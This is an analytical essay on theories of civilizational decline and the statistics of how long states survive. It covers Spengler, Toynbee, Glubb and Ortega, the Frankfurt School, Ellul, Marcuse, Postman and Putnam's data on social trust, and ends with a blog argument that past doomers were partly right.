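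Spengler's failed predictions with clear dates get less attention. He thought Ibsen's plays about marriage and women's independence dealt with the problems of a small urban middle class, which could "scarcely last beyond 1950". The modern women's movement took off in the 1960s, and theatres all over the world still perform *A Doll's House*. In mathematics, he listed Gauss, Cauchy and Riemann under "the concluding thought", and saw the newer set theory as a last extension of their work. Later mathematicians did more than tidy up old mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and five years later Alan Turing worked out what a machine can compute.

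The most impressive prediction is also the most poorly sourced. Engels reports that before his death Spengler predicted the Third Reich would end within ten years. Spengler died on 8 May 1936, and Germany surrendered exactly nine years later. Accounts often describe the prediction as a letter to Hans Frank, a leading Nazi lawyer who later governed occupied Poland. But Engels cites Frank's memoirs, which Frank wrote after the Reich had fallen, so the wording and even the number of years could owe something to hindsight. Spengler could plausibly have made the prediction, because he despised Hitler and had attacked the new regime in print in 1933. But it didn't come from his theory, in which Germany was the nation that would "crown the mighty edifice" of the West, as Rome had crowned the Classical world.

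### Hits a writer gets for nothing

A writer can expect some predictions to come true just because they have no deadline. Suppose he makes ten, each about an event with the same small chance h of happening in any given year, and readers count a hit as soon as the event occurs. The expected number of hits after T years is 10 × (1 − (1 − h)ᵀ).

| Yearly chance of each event | Hits after 25 years | Hits after 50 years | Hits after 100 years |
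|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 3% | 5.3 | 7.8 | 9.5 |

A writer with no insight can therefore see about six in ten predictions come true within a century, even if each event is unlikely in any one year. The other four don't count as misses, because the events could still happen.

The forecast is even easier to fulfill if readers count a strongman elected in any Western country. If each of twenty countries had a 2 percent chance per year of electing someone whom critics would call a strongman, the chance of at least one such election in 25 years would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent. That figure is too high because real elections influence one another, but a single strongman is still weak evidence for the forecast.

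The ten predictions in the table come from long books, and another reader would choose others, so the proportion of correct predictions means little. The pattern is more informative. Spengler did best where he had noticed a cause, such as city people weighing the cost of children or employers looking for cheaper labour. He did worst where he relied on the stage that the West was supposed to have reached, as he did entirely in dating Caesarism.

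### The case against the method

Specialists attacked the book at once. The philosophical journal *Logos* devoted a special issue to its errors, and Spengler corrected many details in the revised edition without changing the theory. Eduard Meyer, a historian of the ancient world, was the best-known academic to take his side. Meyer accepted that cultures develop in parallel but rejected parts of Spengler's account of them. This was reasonable, since a book covering five thousand years will contain mistakes, most of which don't affect the argument.

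Spengler's choice of cases limits his evidence for a universal life cycle to one fairly full comparison and several partial ones. Engels notes that Spengler dealt mainly with the Classical, Arabian and Western cultures and barely sketched the others. The tables support this, because each has only four columns and the cultures in them change. Spengler compares the West with India, the Classical world and Arabia on religion and philosophy; with Egypt, the Classical world and Arabia on art; and with Egypt, the Classical world and China on politics. Only the Classical world is compared with the West in all three. Babylon and Mexico never have a column, and in the Indian column he enters "lost" four times where the theory requires some mathematics or a religious movement.

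Spengler could also move the boundaries between cultures. He treated the first thousand years AD, which include the end of the Roman world, early Christianity and the rise of Islam, as a single "Arabian" culture in which Jews, Zoroastrians, Christians and Muslims all expressed one soul. Engels points out that recent scholars also stress how closely these religions interacted. Even so, an author who can decide where a culture begins and ends can make most of them last about a thousand years. China is the hardest case for Spengler. According to his theory, its history should have been over by AD 220, yet the Chinese later reunited their empire, wrote the poetry of the Tang dynasty and invented printing and gunpowder. Spengler called everything after a civilization's end "historyless", so by definition these later achievements can't count against his theory.

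Another objection concerns the word "organism". An oak ages because of processes in its cells, and it grew from an acorn that carried instructions from other oaks. A civilization has no equivalent of the acorn, and it replaces all its members every century or so with people who start life young. Spengler could not say what in a civilization wears out, and he didn't want to, because he believed that destiny governs history and causes belong to natural science. The fall of Rome, he wrote, showed that "Causality has nothing to do with history". Without a cause, though, he has no way to tell which resemblances matter. His "rule of money" in Egypt is the time of the Hyksos, foreign kings who ruled more than a thousand years before the Egyptians minted a coin. (If states do age, their risk of ending should rise as they get older, which survival statistics can test.)

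The theory also undermines itself. Spengler insisted that every truth holds only for one culture and that outsiders cannot understand another culture's soul. Yet he claimed to know the inner life of eight cultures besides his own well enough to say when each was young and when it was tired.

### Adorno and the defence of Spengler as a poet

The philosopher Theodor Adorno, an exile from Nazi Germany, rejected Spengler's theory in the best-known essay on Spengler from the left. According to Rojek, Adorno complained of a "tyranny of categories", compared the method to astrology, and objected most of all that Spengler made history a mechanical process in which people could never learn to govern themselves. He also thought the defeat of Hitler and Mussolini was evidence against irreversible decline.

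Adorno warned against looking down on Spengler. He thought Spengler had seen more clearly than liberal writers how money controls elections, how parliaments lose their authority, and how people in huge cities come to live like cave dwellers. In a passage that Engels quotes, Adorno says that the forgotten Spengler takes revenge "by threatening to be right", and that hardly any of his opponents were his equal. His praise seems fair as a judgment of Spengler's observations, but Spengler could describe the corruption of Weimar politics very well and still be wrong that it had to end in centuries of Caesars. West Germany had a stable parliament within a few years of the war, with many of the same parties and politicians.

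The best defense of Spengler is that he was not doing science. In the preface to the revised edition, he calls the work "intuitive and depictive through and through" and says that what he has discovered is "true for me". The literary critic Northrop Frye called the book one of the world's great Romantic poems, and Thomas Mann called it an intellectual novel. Read that way, the book shows calculus, cathedrals and credit as belonging together, which may help a reader make sense of Western history, and factual errors such as a wrong date do not refute it. The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga, writing as a critic, came close to this view when he said that Spengler bewitches his readers into forgetting that they know better.

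The reply works for most of the book, but Spengler couldn't consistently use it to defend his predictions. He opened by promising to predetermine history, printed tables with dates, and wrote in 1917 that events had "justified much and refuted nothing". Since he treated events as support for his predictions, he had to accept that events could also refute them. A reader can keep the interpretation without the predictions, but then has no reason to think that the West will end in 2200 or at any other time.

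### Toynbee's challenge and response

The British historian Arnold Toynbee later recalled that when he read Spengler in 1920, he wondered whether there was anything left for him to say. He decided there was, because Spengler had declared that civilizations are born and die but had not explained why. In *A Study of History* (twelve volumes, 1934–1961), Toynbee compared 21 civilizations and tried to supply the explanation.

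In Toynbee's theory, a civilization begins when people meet a difficulty, such as a harsh climate or a hostile neighbour, and respond by changing how they live. When the grasslands of North Africa dried up, for example, some of the inhabitants moved into the swamps of the Nile valley, drained them, and founded Egyptian civilization. The difficulty must be great enough to stimulate people but not so great that it defeats them. Norse settlers produced a richer literature in Iceland than their relatives did in milder Norway, while their colony in harsher Greenland died out.

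In Toynbee's account, a successful response usually creates the next challenge, and a civilization grows as long as it keeps responding successfully. The responses come from a "creative minority", whom everyone else imitates willingly. Breakdown starts when this minority can't find new responses, often because it worships the methods that worked last time. It then holds on to power by force, and the majority stops feeling loyal to it. A long period of wars follows, until one state conquers the rest and imposes peace, as Augustus did in the Mediterranean. Toynbee considered such empires pauses in the decline, though they looked like recoveries.

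Spengler and Toynbee describe similar endings but disagree about whether anyone can avoid them. Toynbee thought civilizations die by suicide, not old age. Every civilization he studied had disintegrated or become petrified after a breakdown, but he denied that this was a law, because each failure was a failure to respond, and people could have responded differently. He refused to say that the West was doomed, and in a 1947 essay he recommended a constitutional world government, a compromise between free enterprise and socialism, and a return to religion. His view of the West is thus a conditional forecast with no date or probability.

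Toynbee's theory gives readers something to act on, which Spengler's doesn't, but it is no easier to test. Toynbee judges how hard a challenge was only by its result. If people cope, he calls the challenge stimulating, and if they fail, he concludes that it was too severe or that they had lost their creativity. To make a forecast, he would have had to rate the challenge and the society before the outcome was known. The Dutch historian Pieter Geyl, who debated him on BBC radio in 1948, objected that Toynbee picked examples to fit his theory and then presented it as if he had derived it from the facts.

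His dates show the same problem. Toynbee put the breakdown of Greco-Roman civilization at 431 BC, when Athens and Sparta went to war. Plato, Aristotle, Euclid and Archimedes all worked after that, and the western Roman Empire did not fall for another nine centuries. He put the breakdown of the later Chinese civilization at AD 878, before the Song dynasty. Under the Song, the Chinese issued paper money, printed with movable type and steered ships by compass. Someone in Song China who accepted Toynbee's diagnosis would have learned almost nothing from it about the next three hundred years.

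## Whether states and empires grow old: the survival data

The life-cycle theories of Ibn Khaldun and Spengler are right only if old societies are more likely than young ones to end in the coming year. A historian can tell the history of any state that has ended as a story of ageing, whether or not age contributed to its end, because every state grows older before it ends. A restaurant's wine glasses all break eventually, for example, but a waiter is about as likely to drop a glass on its thousandth day as on its first. Researchers can check whether the risk rises with age by taking lists of states and their dates and applying the methods that actuaries use for human deaths.

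### Hazard and survival

The survival function S(t) is the share of states that last at least t years. The hazard rate h(t) is roughly the chance that a state which has lasted t years ends in the next one. Formally, it is the rate at which the survivors are ending at that age:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

If the hazard is the same at every age, call it 1/τ. The survival function is then

S(t) = e^(−t/τ)

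which is an exponential distribution with a mean of τ years. The chance that a state already s years old lasts another t years is S(s + t)/S(s), or e^(−t/τ). The s cancels, so age makes no difference. Statisticians call such a distribution memoryless, and the exponential is the only one, according to *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (2018).

A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. A house sparrow's risk hardly depends on its age. More surprisingly, the same is true of the reigns of Chinese emperors. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that reigns from 221 BC to AD 1911 ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years, even though the emperors themselves were ageing.

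### Three studies

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman analyzed how long 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600 lasted, using durations compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. He found that an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years fitted well. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints the data, so anyone can count how many empires ended in their first century, their second, and so on.

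| Age reached | Empires left | Ended within the next 100 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 18 | 44% |
| 100 | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| 200 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 300 | 9 | 5 | 56% |

A constant hazard with Arbesman's mean would give 37 percent in every row. The last row looks worse, but it covers only nine empires. In the first row, only two of the 41 empires lasted 50 years or less, while an exponential distribution predicts about eight. Either young empires were unusually safe, or historians tend to leave short-lived ones off their lists.

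Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years, using a database that economists had built to study trade. The empires lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. Both figures are close to those of an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean and the median is the mean times ln 2, here about 207. Ciliberti ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted survival curves. The p-value was 0.71, far above the 0.05 threshold below which researchers usually reject a model.

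The third study, *The vulnerability of aging states* by Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), found that states do age. In its survival analysis of 324 premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, adds in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Bangladesh Post, 2025, reprinted from the BBC) that 291 polities from a second database, Seshat, showed the same pattern. The pattern also remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived.

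### Why the results differ

A p-value of 0.71 means that if lifetimes were exponential, samples of this size would show a gap at least as large 71 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the exponential is 71 percent likely to be right. In the text, Ciliberti calls the result "strong evidence" for the exponential model, but he concedes in a footnote that a high p-value doesn't prove it. He also estimated the mean from the same 168 empires he tested, which makes the standard test too lenient, though the data would very probably have passed a stricter version too.

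The larger problem is that the test can miss moderate ageing. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.25 percent, doubles over the first 200 years and then stays at 0.5 percent. These invented rates give an average life of about 240 years. By a rough calculation, a sample of 168 such states would still pass Ciliberti's test more often than not. His result is therefore good evidence against the kind of ageing people undergo, but weak evidence against the kind Scheffer and colleagues report.

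Tony Harper has published conflicting results on whether a civilization's risk of ending rises with age. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, he analysed 87 civilizations from an earlier list of Kemp's and found a constant risk of about 0.35 percent a year. *A Survivorship Pattern of Civilizations and Its Consequences* covers the same period, 3000 BC to AD 1000, but reports a risk that rises with age. With fewer than a hundred cases, the choice of method can probably decide the result.

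The lists also differ in what they count as one state. Rome shows how much freedom this leaves.

| List | Treatment of Rome |
|---|---|
| Arbesman | Rome 400 years, Byzantium 350 |
| Ciliberti | Just over 1,000 years each for the Roman and Byzantine Empires |
| Kemp | The change from Republic to Empire can count as an ending |

Arbesman's figure for Byzantium makes sense only if Taagepera was measuring how long an empire stayed large, since Constantinople did not fall until 1453. Ciliberti describes Rome and Byzantium as "one long political entity" but lists them separately among his longest-lived empires, so it is unclear whether he merged them. He gives each Chinese dynasty its own entry, so China contributes many short lifespans where Rome contributes one or two very long ones. Old states look safe when very long lifespans are left whole, but fragile when they are split at each change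 of dynasty.

Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains how he built the list that Scheffer and colleagues used. He left out 30 polities whose dates or statehood were too uncertain, including Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's data. He also required institutions that did not depend on a ruler's charisma. That is a sensible test of statehood, but it excludes conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died, such as Attila's. A list without them will show a low risk in the early years whether or not young states are safer.

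The levelling-off is also ambiguous, because individual states could keep ageing while the average risk for the whole group stays flat. If some states are sturdier than others, the weak ones end first and leave mostly sturdy ones at high ages, which lowers the average risk at those ages.

Scheffer and colleagues still have the better evidence on young states, because they had more cases, used two databases and tried both early and late estimates for disputed dates. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) also offers a plausible mechanism, based on a computer model of Eurasian states between 1500 BC and AD 1500. In the model, the warrior class keeps growing after a state has run out of land to conquer, until its members fight each other over the spoils and split the state. A young, expanding state is safe from this for a while, but age matters in the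 model only because it gives expansion time to stop.

### The chance of ending within fifty years

If the hazard is constant, the chance that a state ends within the next t years is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is the mean lifespan. Over 50 years, Ciliberti's mean of 298 years gives a chance of about 15 percent, and Arbesman's shorter mean gives about 20 percent. The last two columns use the invented rates from above, in which the risk doubles over two centuries.

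| Years ahead | Constant, mean 298 | Constant, mean 220 | Doubling risk, new state | Doubling risk, state over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| 50 | 15% | 20% | 13% | 22% |
| 100 | 29% | 37% | 27% | 39% |

So even if states do age, ignoring it would introduce little error into a 50-year forecast, unless the real increase is much steeper than a doubling. The choice between the two means matters nearly as much as aging does. An author who says that an old empire will probably fall within a lifetime needs other evidence about that empire, because its age alone doesn't bring the probability close to 50 percent.

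A state's risk of ending rises over roughly its first 200 years and then levels off, so 200 years is not a deadline. In the invented example, a state that reaches 200 can expect another 200 years on average, and so can one that reaches 600. Andrew Curry's article on the study for the website Resilience has a title that misleadingly implies a deadline, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), but the article itself quotes the researchers as saying that new states have "some benefit of youth" which fades over about 200 years.

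### Glubb's 250 years

The best-known claim that empires have a fixed life span comes from Sir John Glubb, a British officer who commanded Jordan's Arab Legion. In *The Fate of Empires and Search for Survival* (1976), he listed eleven empires that had lasted between 207 and 267 years, and put the normal span at about 250 years, or ten generations. He wrote in his closing summary, reprinted in Isegoria's *Sir John Glubb summarizes his own Fate of Empires*, that the average had not varied for 3,000 years. He thought empires passed through ages of pioneers, conquests, commerce, affluence and intellect before a final age of decadence.

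His own eleven figures average 238 years. The more serious problem is that they are so close together, all between 207 and 267 years. Only three of the 41 empires in Arbesman's data fall in that range. An exponential distribution with Ciliberti's mean puts about 9 percent of empires there, so the chance that eleven picked at random would all fall inside it is less than one in a hundred billion.

Glubb got similar lifespans by choosing the dates, which he admitted were "largely arbitrary". He ended the Ottoman Empire in 1570, about 350 years before it was abolished, and the Roman Empire in AD 180, because he said only confusion followed. He started Romanov Russia in 1682, though the first Romanov became tsar in 1613. He treated Alexander's successors, who fought each other, as one empire. Nebuchadnezzar's Babylonian Empire lasted only 74 years, which he explained by saying that not all empires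 live out their full span, just as some people die in accidents. With that exception, a short-lived empire can't count against the theory, and a long-lived one can be made to fit by dating the start of its decline early enough.

A defender could say that Glubb was measuring how long empires stayed great rather than how long they existed, and that the Ottomans were past their best by the late sixteenth century. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it requires a rule for when greatness starts and stops, and Glubb gave none.

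The United States turned 250 in July 2026, and Whitley (2026), in *Fate of America*, a column that invokes Glubb, called the birthday a "grim portent". Even by Glubb's method, 1776 is the wrong starting date. He used "empire" to mean a great power, and he dated the Roman Republic's span from 260 BC, when it came to dominate Italy, about two and a half centuries after its traditional founding. If American greatness began with the victory over Spain in 1898, Glubb's 250 years end in 2148. If the hazard is constant, the birthday has no significance. If Scheffer and colleagues' pattern applies to the United States, its risk stopped rising in about the 1970s.

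Most empires don't reach 250 years, but this would be true even if they didn't age. With a constant hazard, 57 percent end before then if the mean lifespan is 298 years, and 68 percent if it is 220. An empire aged 249 would be no more likely to end in the next year than one aged 20.

### Whether empires shrink before they end

Life-cycle theories also predict a long decline before the end. Ciliberti tested this by counting how many present-day countries each empire covered at each stage of its life. On average, empires grew for the first 80 percent of their lives and then shrank somewhat, but they were still close to their average size when they ended. The shrinking occurred mostly in empires that lasted more than three centuries. Shorter-lived empires typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they fell.

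The measure is crude, since an empire that lost half of what is now India would show no change. It also covers only territory, and an empire can decay without losing any. But it gives little support to the idea that empires normally decline visibly before they end.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, reach a more traditional conclusion. They describe an empire's territory x with the equation

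dx/dt = r·x·(1 − e^(αt))

where time runs from the peak. Before the peak the term in brackets is positive and the empire grows. Afterwards it is negative and the empire shrinks, ever faster in proportion to its size. They interpret the exponential as the rising cost of administration, and report a good fit for fourteen empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany.

They chose fourteen empires that had all risen and fallen, so the fit can't show that empires in general must fall. They also removed "implausibly abrupt" changes from the records before fitting a smooth curve. One was Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, which they attributed to reporting conventions. But Brazil declared independence in 1822, and a theory of gradual decline has the most trouble explaining sudden losses like that.

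Their evidence for the mechanism is also thin. Britain's Colonial Service grew at about the rate the model requires, but it added some 7,000 of its 18,000 posts after 1947, when the empire was breaking up. Qing spending rose largely because the dynasty was fighting rebellions, so the increase may have been a result of its troubles. Nazi Germany shrank because Allied armies were advancing into it.

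### Endings, decline and welfare

None of these studies measures decline in most of the senses that writers on the subject cared about. Kemp's list counts a coup by a Chinese warlord and the breakdown of a whole society as the same kind of event, and he says a next step is to separate them. Spain lost its empire and its rank among the powers but still exists, so a list of when states ended would miss most of what Spaniards complained about. Spengler could also object that each of his cultures contained many states, and that one state's fall is little evidence of its culture's age.

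As with the colonial empires, the end of a state need not be bad for the people in it. Kemp and his co-authors cite an estimate that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. Many communities survived the collapse of such states, and some prospered.

The rates don't fit modern states well either. The list of 324 stops at 1800. Over the past 50 years the world has had roughly 175 sovereign states at a time. If their mean life were 298 years, about 29 of them would have ended. Only about half a dozen disappeared, including the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and East Germany. Counting every revolution and successful coup as an ending, as lists of ancient states often do, would raise the number well above 29.

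## Loss of freedom amid comfort: twentieth-century cultural pessimism

In the twentieth century, several writers argued that modern societies would go on getting richer while the people in them lost their freedom or their capacity for serious thought, and that most people would be too comfortable to mind. Statistics on how long states survive can't test this theory, because the state it describes never falls. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), for example, citizens take a drug called soma whenever they feel uneasy. Bruni had already separated Rome's power from its citizens' liberty, but his Romans, unlike the people in these modern accounts, could still resent the loss.

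### Butler's letter and Forster's story

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, The Press, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals, with usefulness to people doing the work of natural selection. People keep making machines more powerful and better at regulating themselves, so Butler concluded that machines would eventually rule. Humans would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and "probably better off" than before. The machines would treat them kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. (The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment concerns what happens when that need ends.)

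Butler proposed destroying every machine at once. He wrote that if anyone called this impossible, the objection proved "that the mischief is already done". A society that keeps its machines therefore confirms the theory, even if its members feel free. Butler was at least half joking, since he also imagined "a fertile union between two steam engines", but later authors used similar reasoning seriously.

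The novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined such a servitude in *The Machine Stops*. People live underground in identical rooms, where the Machine supplies food, music and baths at the press of a button, and they talk to one another through glowing plates. Vashti, a lecturer, knows several thousand people and can't bear to be near any of them. No one alive understands the whole Machine. When sighing noises spoil the music and the bath water starts to stink, people complain to a committee, then get used to the faults. They panic only when their beds stop arriving. Some time later the communication system fails everywhere at once, and Vashti's civilization collapses in darkness.

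Forster's version is easier to test than Butler's because contentment does visible harm. People who adapt to faults stop getting them repaired, and eventually something breaks. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* says that critics neglected the story for decades and that its world bears "an unsettling resemblance to our own". Its video calls and remote lectures are familiar today, but Forster also thought that people would give up travelling once every place had become alike. His airships fly almost empty, whereas tourists today make well over a billion international trips a year.

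### Five arguments

In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset noted that Europe's population never passed 180 million before 1800 but reached 460 million by 1914. He thought this growth was too fast for schools to pass on more than the techniques of modern life. The result, he argued, was the "mass-man", found in every social class, who asks nothing special of himself. His life is easier and safer than that of the most powerful people of earlier ages, and he takes this comfort for granted. Ortega compared him to a spoilt child, and to a hungry mob that looks for bread by wrecking the bakeries, and believed such people would not make the effort that keeps a civilization going.

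Unusually for a cultural pessimist, Ortega gave a deadline. He wrote that if the mass-man remained master of Europe, "thirty years will suffice to send our continent back to barbarism". What Europeans did between 1939 and 1945 can fairly be called barbarism. But Ortega expected legal and industrial technique to vanish, and the states that fought the war kept both. By 1960 western Europe was richer than ever. Nobody can say whether his condition held, because he gave no way to tell when the mass-man had lost control. The National Interest's *Ortega and the Myth of the Mass* adds that nobody believes he is a mass-man himself. It repeats a joke told by Spengler's critic Adorno and the German philosopher Max Horkheimer, in which a packed stadium wildly applauds an orator for saying that massification is the cause of all that is wrong.

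In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Horkheimer and Adorno argued that people had learned to reason in order to master nature and free themselves from fear, but had come to value reason only as a tool of mastery, which managers and officials then used on other people. Their main example was the culture industry, their name for the film studios and radio networks that made songs and stories to a formula. Audiences were tired from work and wanted something that took no effort. Horkheimer and Adorno considered the choice between one studio and another mostly an illusion, like the choice between a Chrysler and a General Motors car. They wrote that people saw through the advertisements but bought the products anyway.

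The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that nobody controls the spread of "technique", his word for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, from the assembly line to propaganda. He thought firms and armies have no real choice, because those that refuse a more efficient method lose to those that adopt it. Each technique also creates problems that only another technique seems able to solve. Spengler had likewise believed that owners and workers end up obeying the machine. Ellul added that psychologists, broadcasters and advertisers would adapt people to the strain until they were happy in conditions that should have made them miserable. In the 1964 American edition, he named three things that could upset his forecast: a general war, an act of God, or enough people seeing the danger and deciding to resist it.

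Herbert Marcuse made the most systematic case in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). TheCollector's *Herbert Marcuse's One-Dimensional Man* links his criticism of technological thinking to that of his former colleagues Horkheimer and Adorno. Marcuse argued that a society that keeps raising living standards makes opposition look pointless and teaches people to want things that tie them to it. He called these wants "false needs", which powerful interests impose on people and which keep toil and injustice going. They included most of the desire to relax and have fun. Only the needs for food, clothing and housing had an unqualified claim to be met. If a worker and his boss watched the same television programme, Marcuse took this as a sign that the worker had adopted needs that preserve the existing order, not that classes had disappeared. He thought automation could have reduced necessary work to very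 little, but people went on working to buy what they had learned to want.

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the American critic Neil Postman blamed television. He argued that every medium favours some kinds of talk over others. Print suits long arguments, and in 1854 an audience in Illinois listened to Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas for about seven hours, with a break for dinner. Television has to be interesting to look at, so it turns politics, news and religion into entertainment. Postman therefore thought Huxley a better guide than George Orwell, because there is no need to ban books if people don't want to read them. Part of his case can be measured, and the media scholar Daniel Hallin found that the average clip of a presidential candidate speaking on American network news shrank from 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988.

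### When contentment is a symptom

If a theory predicts that people will feel content in bad conditions, a survey that finds contentment can't refute it. That is reasonable, because people do get used to such conditions. But it is a problem if discontent can't refute the theory either, and Marcuse's text offers an explanation for almost anything people might say or do.

| Observation | Marcuse's interpretation |
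|---|---|
| People say they are satisfied | Satisfying false needs is "euphoria in unhappiness" |
| People say their needs are their own | Their answer counts only once they are free to give it |
| People turn to Zen, existentialism or the beat life | The status quo digests such protest "as part of its healthy diet" |
| People protest by the usual political means | This is ineffective, and perhaps dangerous because it preserves the illusion that the people rule |
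| No opposition appears | Change is as necessary as ever |
| The government makes concessions to the poor | The system is rich enough to afford them |

No finding can support a theory whichever way it turns out. Let T be the theory and C the finding that people are content. Before anyone looks, the probability of T must equal the average of its two possible later values, weighted by how likely each finding is:

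P(T) = P(T | C) × P(C) + P(T | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose a reader thinks the theory has a 40 percent chance of being true and a survey has a 70 percent chance of finding people content. If a finding of contentment would raise the reader's estimate to 50 percent, a finding of discontent must lower it to about 17 percent, because 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.17 is about 0.4. A reader who would become more confident in the theory either way has made a mistake. If neither result would change the reader's estimate, contentment is irrelevant to the theory, which needs other evidence.

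In an introduction reprinted in *One-dimensional Society*, Marcuse asks whether the lack of opposition refutes his theory. He admits that he will waver "between two contradictory hypotheses": that industrial society can hold back fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and that forces exist that could break through. He did not think a clear answer was possible. In 1966, according to Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong* (2021), Students for a Democratic Society, a leading organisation of the American New Left, put the book on its curriculum. Its readers were soon protesting in large numbers, and by 1969 Marcuse had become much more hopeful. He deserves credit for changing his mind, though he never said beforehand what would change it.

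In *On Marcuse*, published in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1969) objected that a rational person must state beliefs so that it is clear what would count as evidence against them. He also warned of a political danger, that if most people can't perceive their true needs, a minority that can, including Marcuse, must speak for them. This political criticism is fair to Marcuse's 1965 essay on tolerance, which proposed withdrawing toleration from movements of the right, but unfair to his 1964 book, in which he calls any tribunal that decides other people's needs "reprehensible".

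Marcuse also offered a standard that doesn't depend on how people feel. He wrote that a society's resources "are calculable", so anyone can compare how much people work with how much they would need to. Americans now produce more than twice as much per hour as in 1964, yet still work most of the hours they worked then. That fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people want bigger houses and better medicine. A researcher could try to distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether people began to work and spend more in places where commercial television arrived early.

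### What Putnam measured

The political scientist Robert Putnam quantified a claim of this kind. In a 1995 article and a book, *Bowling Alone* (2000), he argued that Americans had grown richer and better educated since the 1960s but had lost touch with one another. The title refers to the decline of league bowling, which fell by 40 percent between 1980 and 1993 while the number of Americans who bowled rose by 10 percent.

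Putnam used several independent sources. The General Social Survey, which academics have run since 1972, covers trust and group membership. The Roper polls recorded whether hundreds of thousands of people had attended a public meeting or served on a committee in the past year. A commercial survey for the advertising agency DDB Needham tracked how often people went to club meetings or had friends to dinner. In that survey, attendance at club meetings fell from about twelve times a year in the mid-1970s to five in 1999. Putnam also compiled membership records of national associations over most of the century. None of these series depends on whether people felt content, and any of them could have risen.

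Critics accepted most of the figures but disputed what they meant. The pollster Everett Ladd pointed out that many parents had left the national Parent-Teacher Association, one of Putnam's examples, for local groups that its records missed. The sociologist Robert Wuthnow found that about 40 percent of Americans belonged to a small group, such as a Bible class or a support group. The economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn found smaller declines than Putnam had, and attributed much of the fall in entertaining at home to women taking paid jobs. If they are right, some of the earlier socializing depended on women having few other options.

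Later data let anyone check whether the trends continued.

| Measure | Up to the 1990s | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Say most people can be trusted | 58% in 1960, 37% in 1993 | 34% in 2018 |
| Belong to a church, synagogue or mosque | 73% in 1937, 70% in 1999 | 47% in 2020 |
| Eligible voters who vote for president | About 64% in 1960, 52% in 1996 | About 66% in 2020 |
| Volunteer | Rising slightly | 28% in 2023, much as in the early 2000s |

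Putnam was right about trust, and the steep fall in religious membership came after his book. Official time-use surveys also show that Americans spent about a fifth less time socialising in person in 2023 than in 2003. Voter turnout rose instead, and in 2020 it was the highest in more than a century. In 2006 three sociologists reported that the share of Americans with nobody to confide in had nearly tripled since 1985, to about a quarter, but later researchers traced much of the rise to how the interviewers had asked the question.

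Putnam blamed television for perhaps a quarter of the decline in civic engagement, and the replacement of a civic-minded generation by its children for about half. The economist Benjamin Olken tested the effect of television in Indonesia, where mountains give some villages better reception than others. Villagers with better reception watched more, joined fewer groups and trusted others less, but he found no sign that their villages were worse governed. His study is stronger evidence for Postman's suspicion of television than anything in Postman's own book, though findings from Javanese villages may not apply to American suburbs.

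### "The Doomers Were Right"

Even when a change is well measured, whether it counts as a decline depends on the standard used to judge it. In October 2025 the blogger algon33 published "The Doomers Were Right", a reply to the common argument that nobody should take the next warning seriously, because people once feared books, looms, coffee shops and television and the world has thrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, had compared fears of AI to old fears about coffee.

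algon33 answers that many of the feared changes happened. Books did make people worse at reciting epics from memory. Looms did put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses did breed revolutionaries. Divorce became easier and more common. The warnings were often exaggerated and usually left out the benefits, which algon33 thinks outweighed the harm. But algon33 makes this judgement by modern values, and the people who gave the warnings had different ones. Later generations grew up with the changes and mostly stopped minding.

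Some of the examples hold up better than others. In 1675 Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses as centres of sedition, and in July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before the fall of the Bastille. algon33 writes that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but American 17-year-olds scored about the same on the national reading test in 2012 as in 1971. The American divorce rate more than doubled between 1960 and 1980, but it has since fallen by more than half, partly because fewer people marry.

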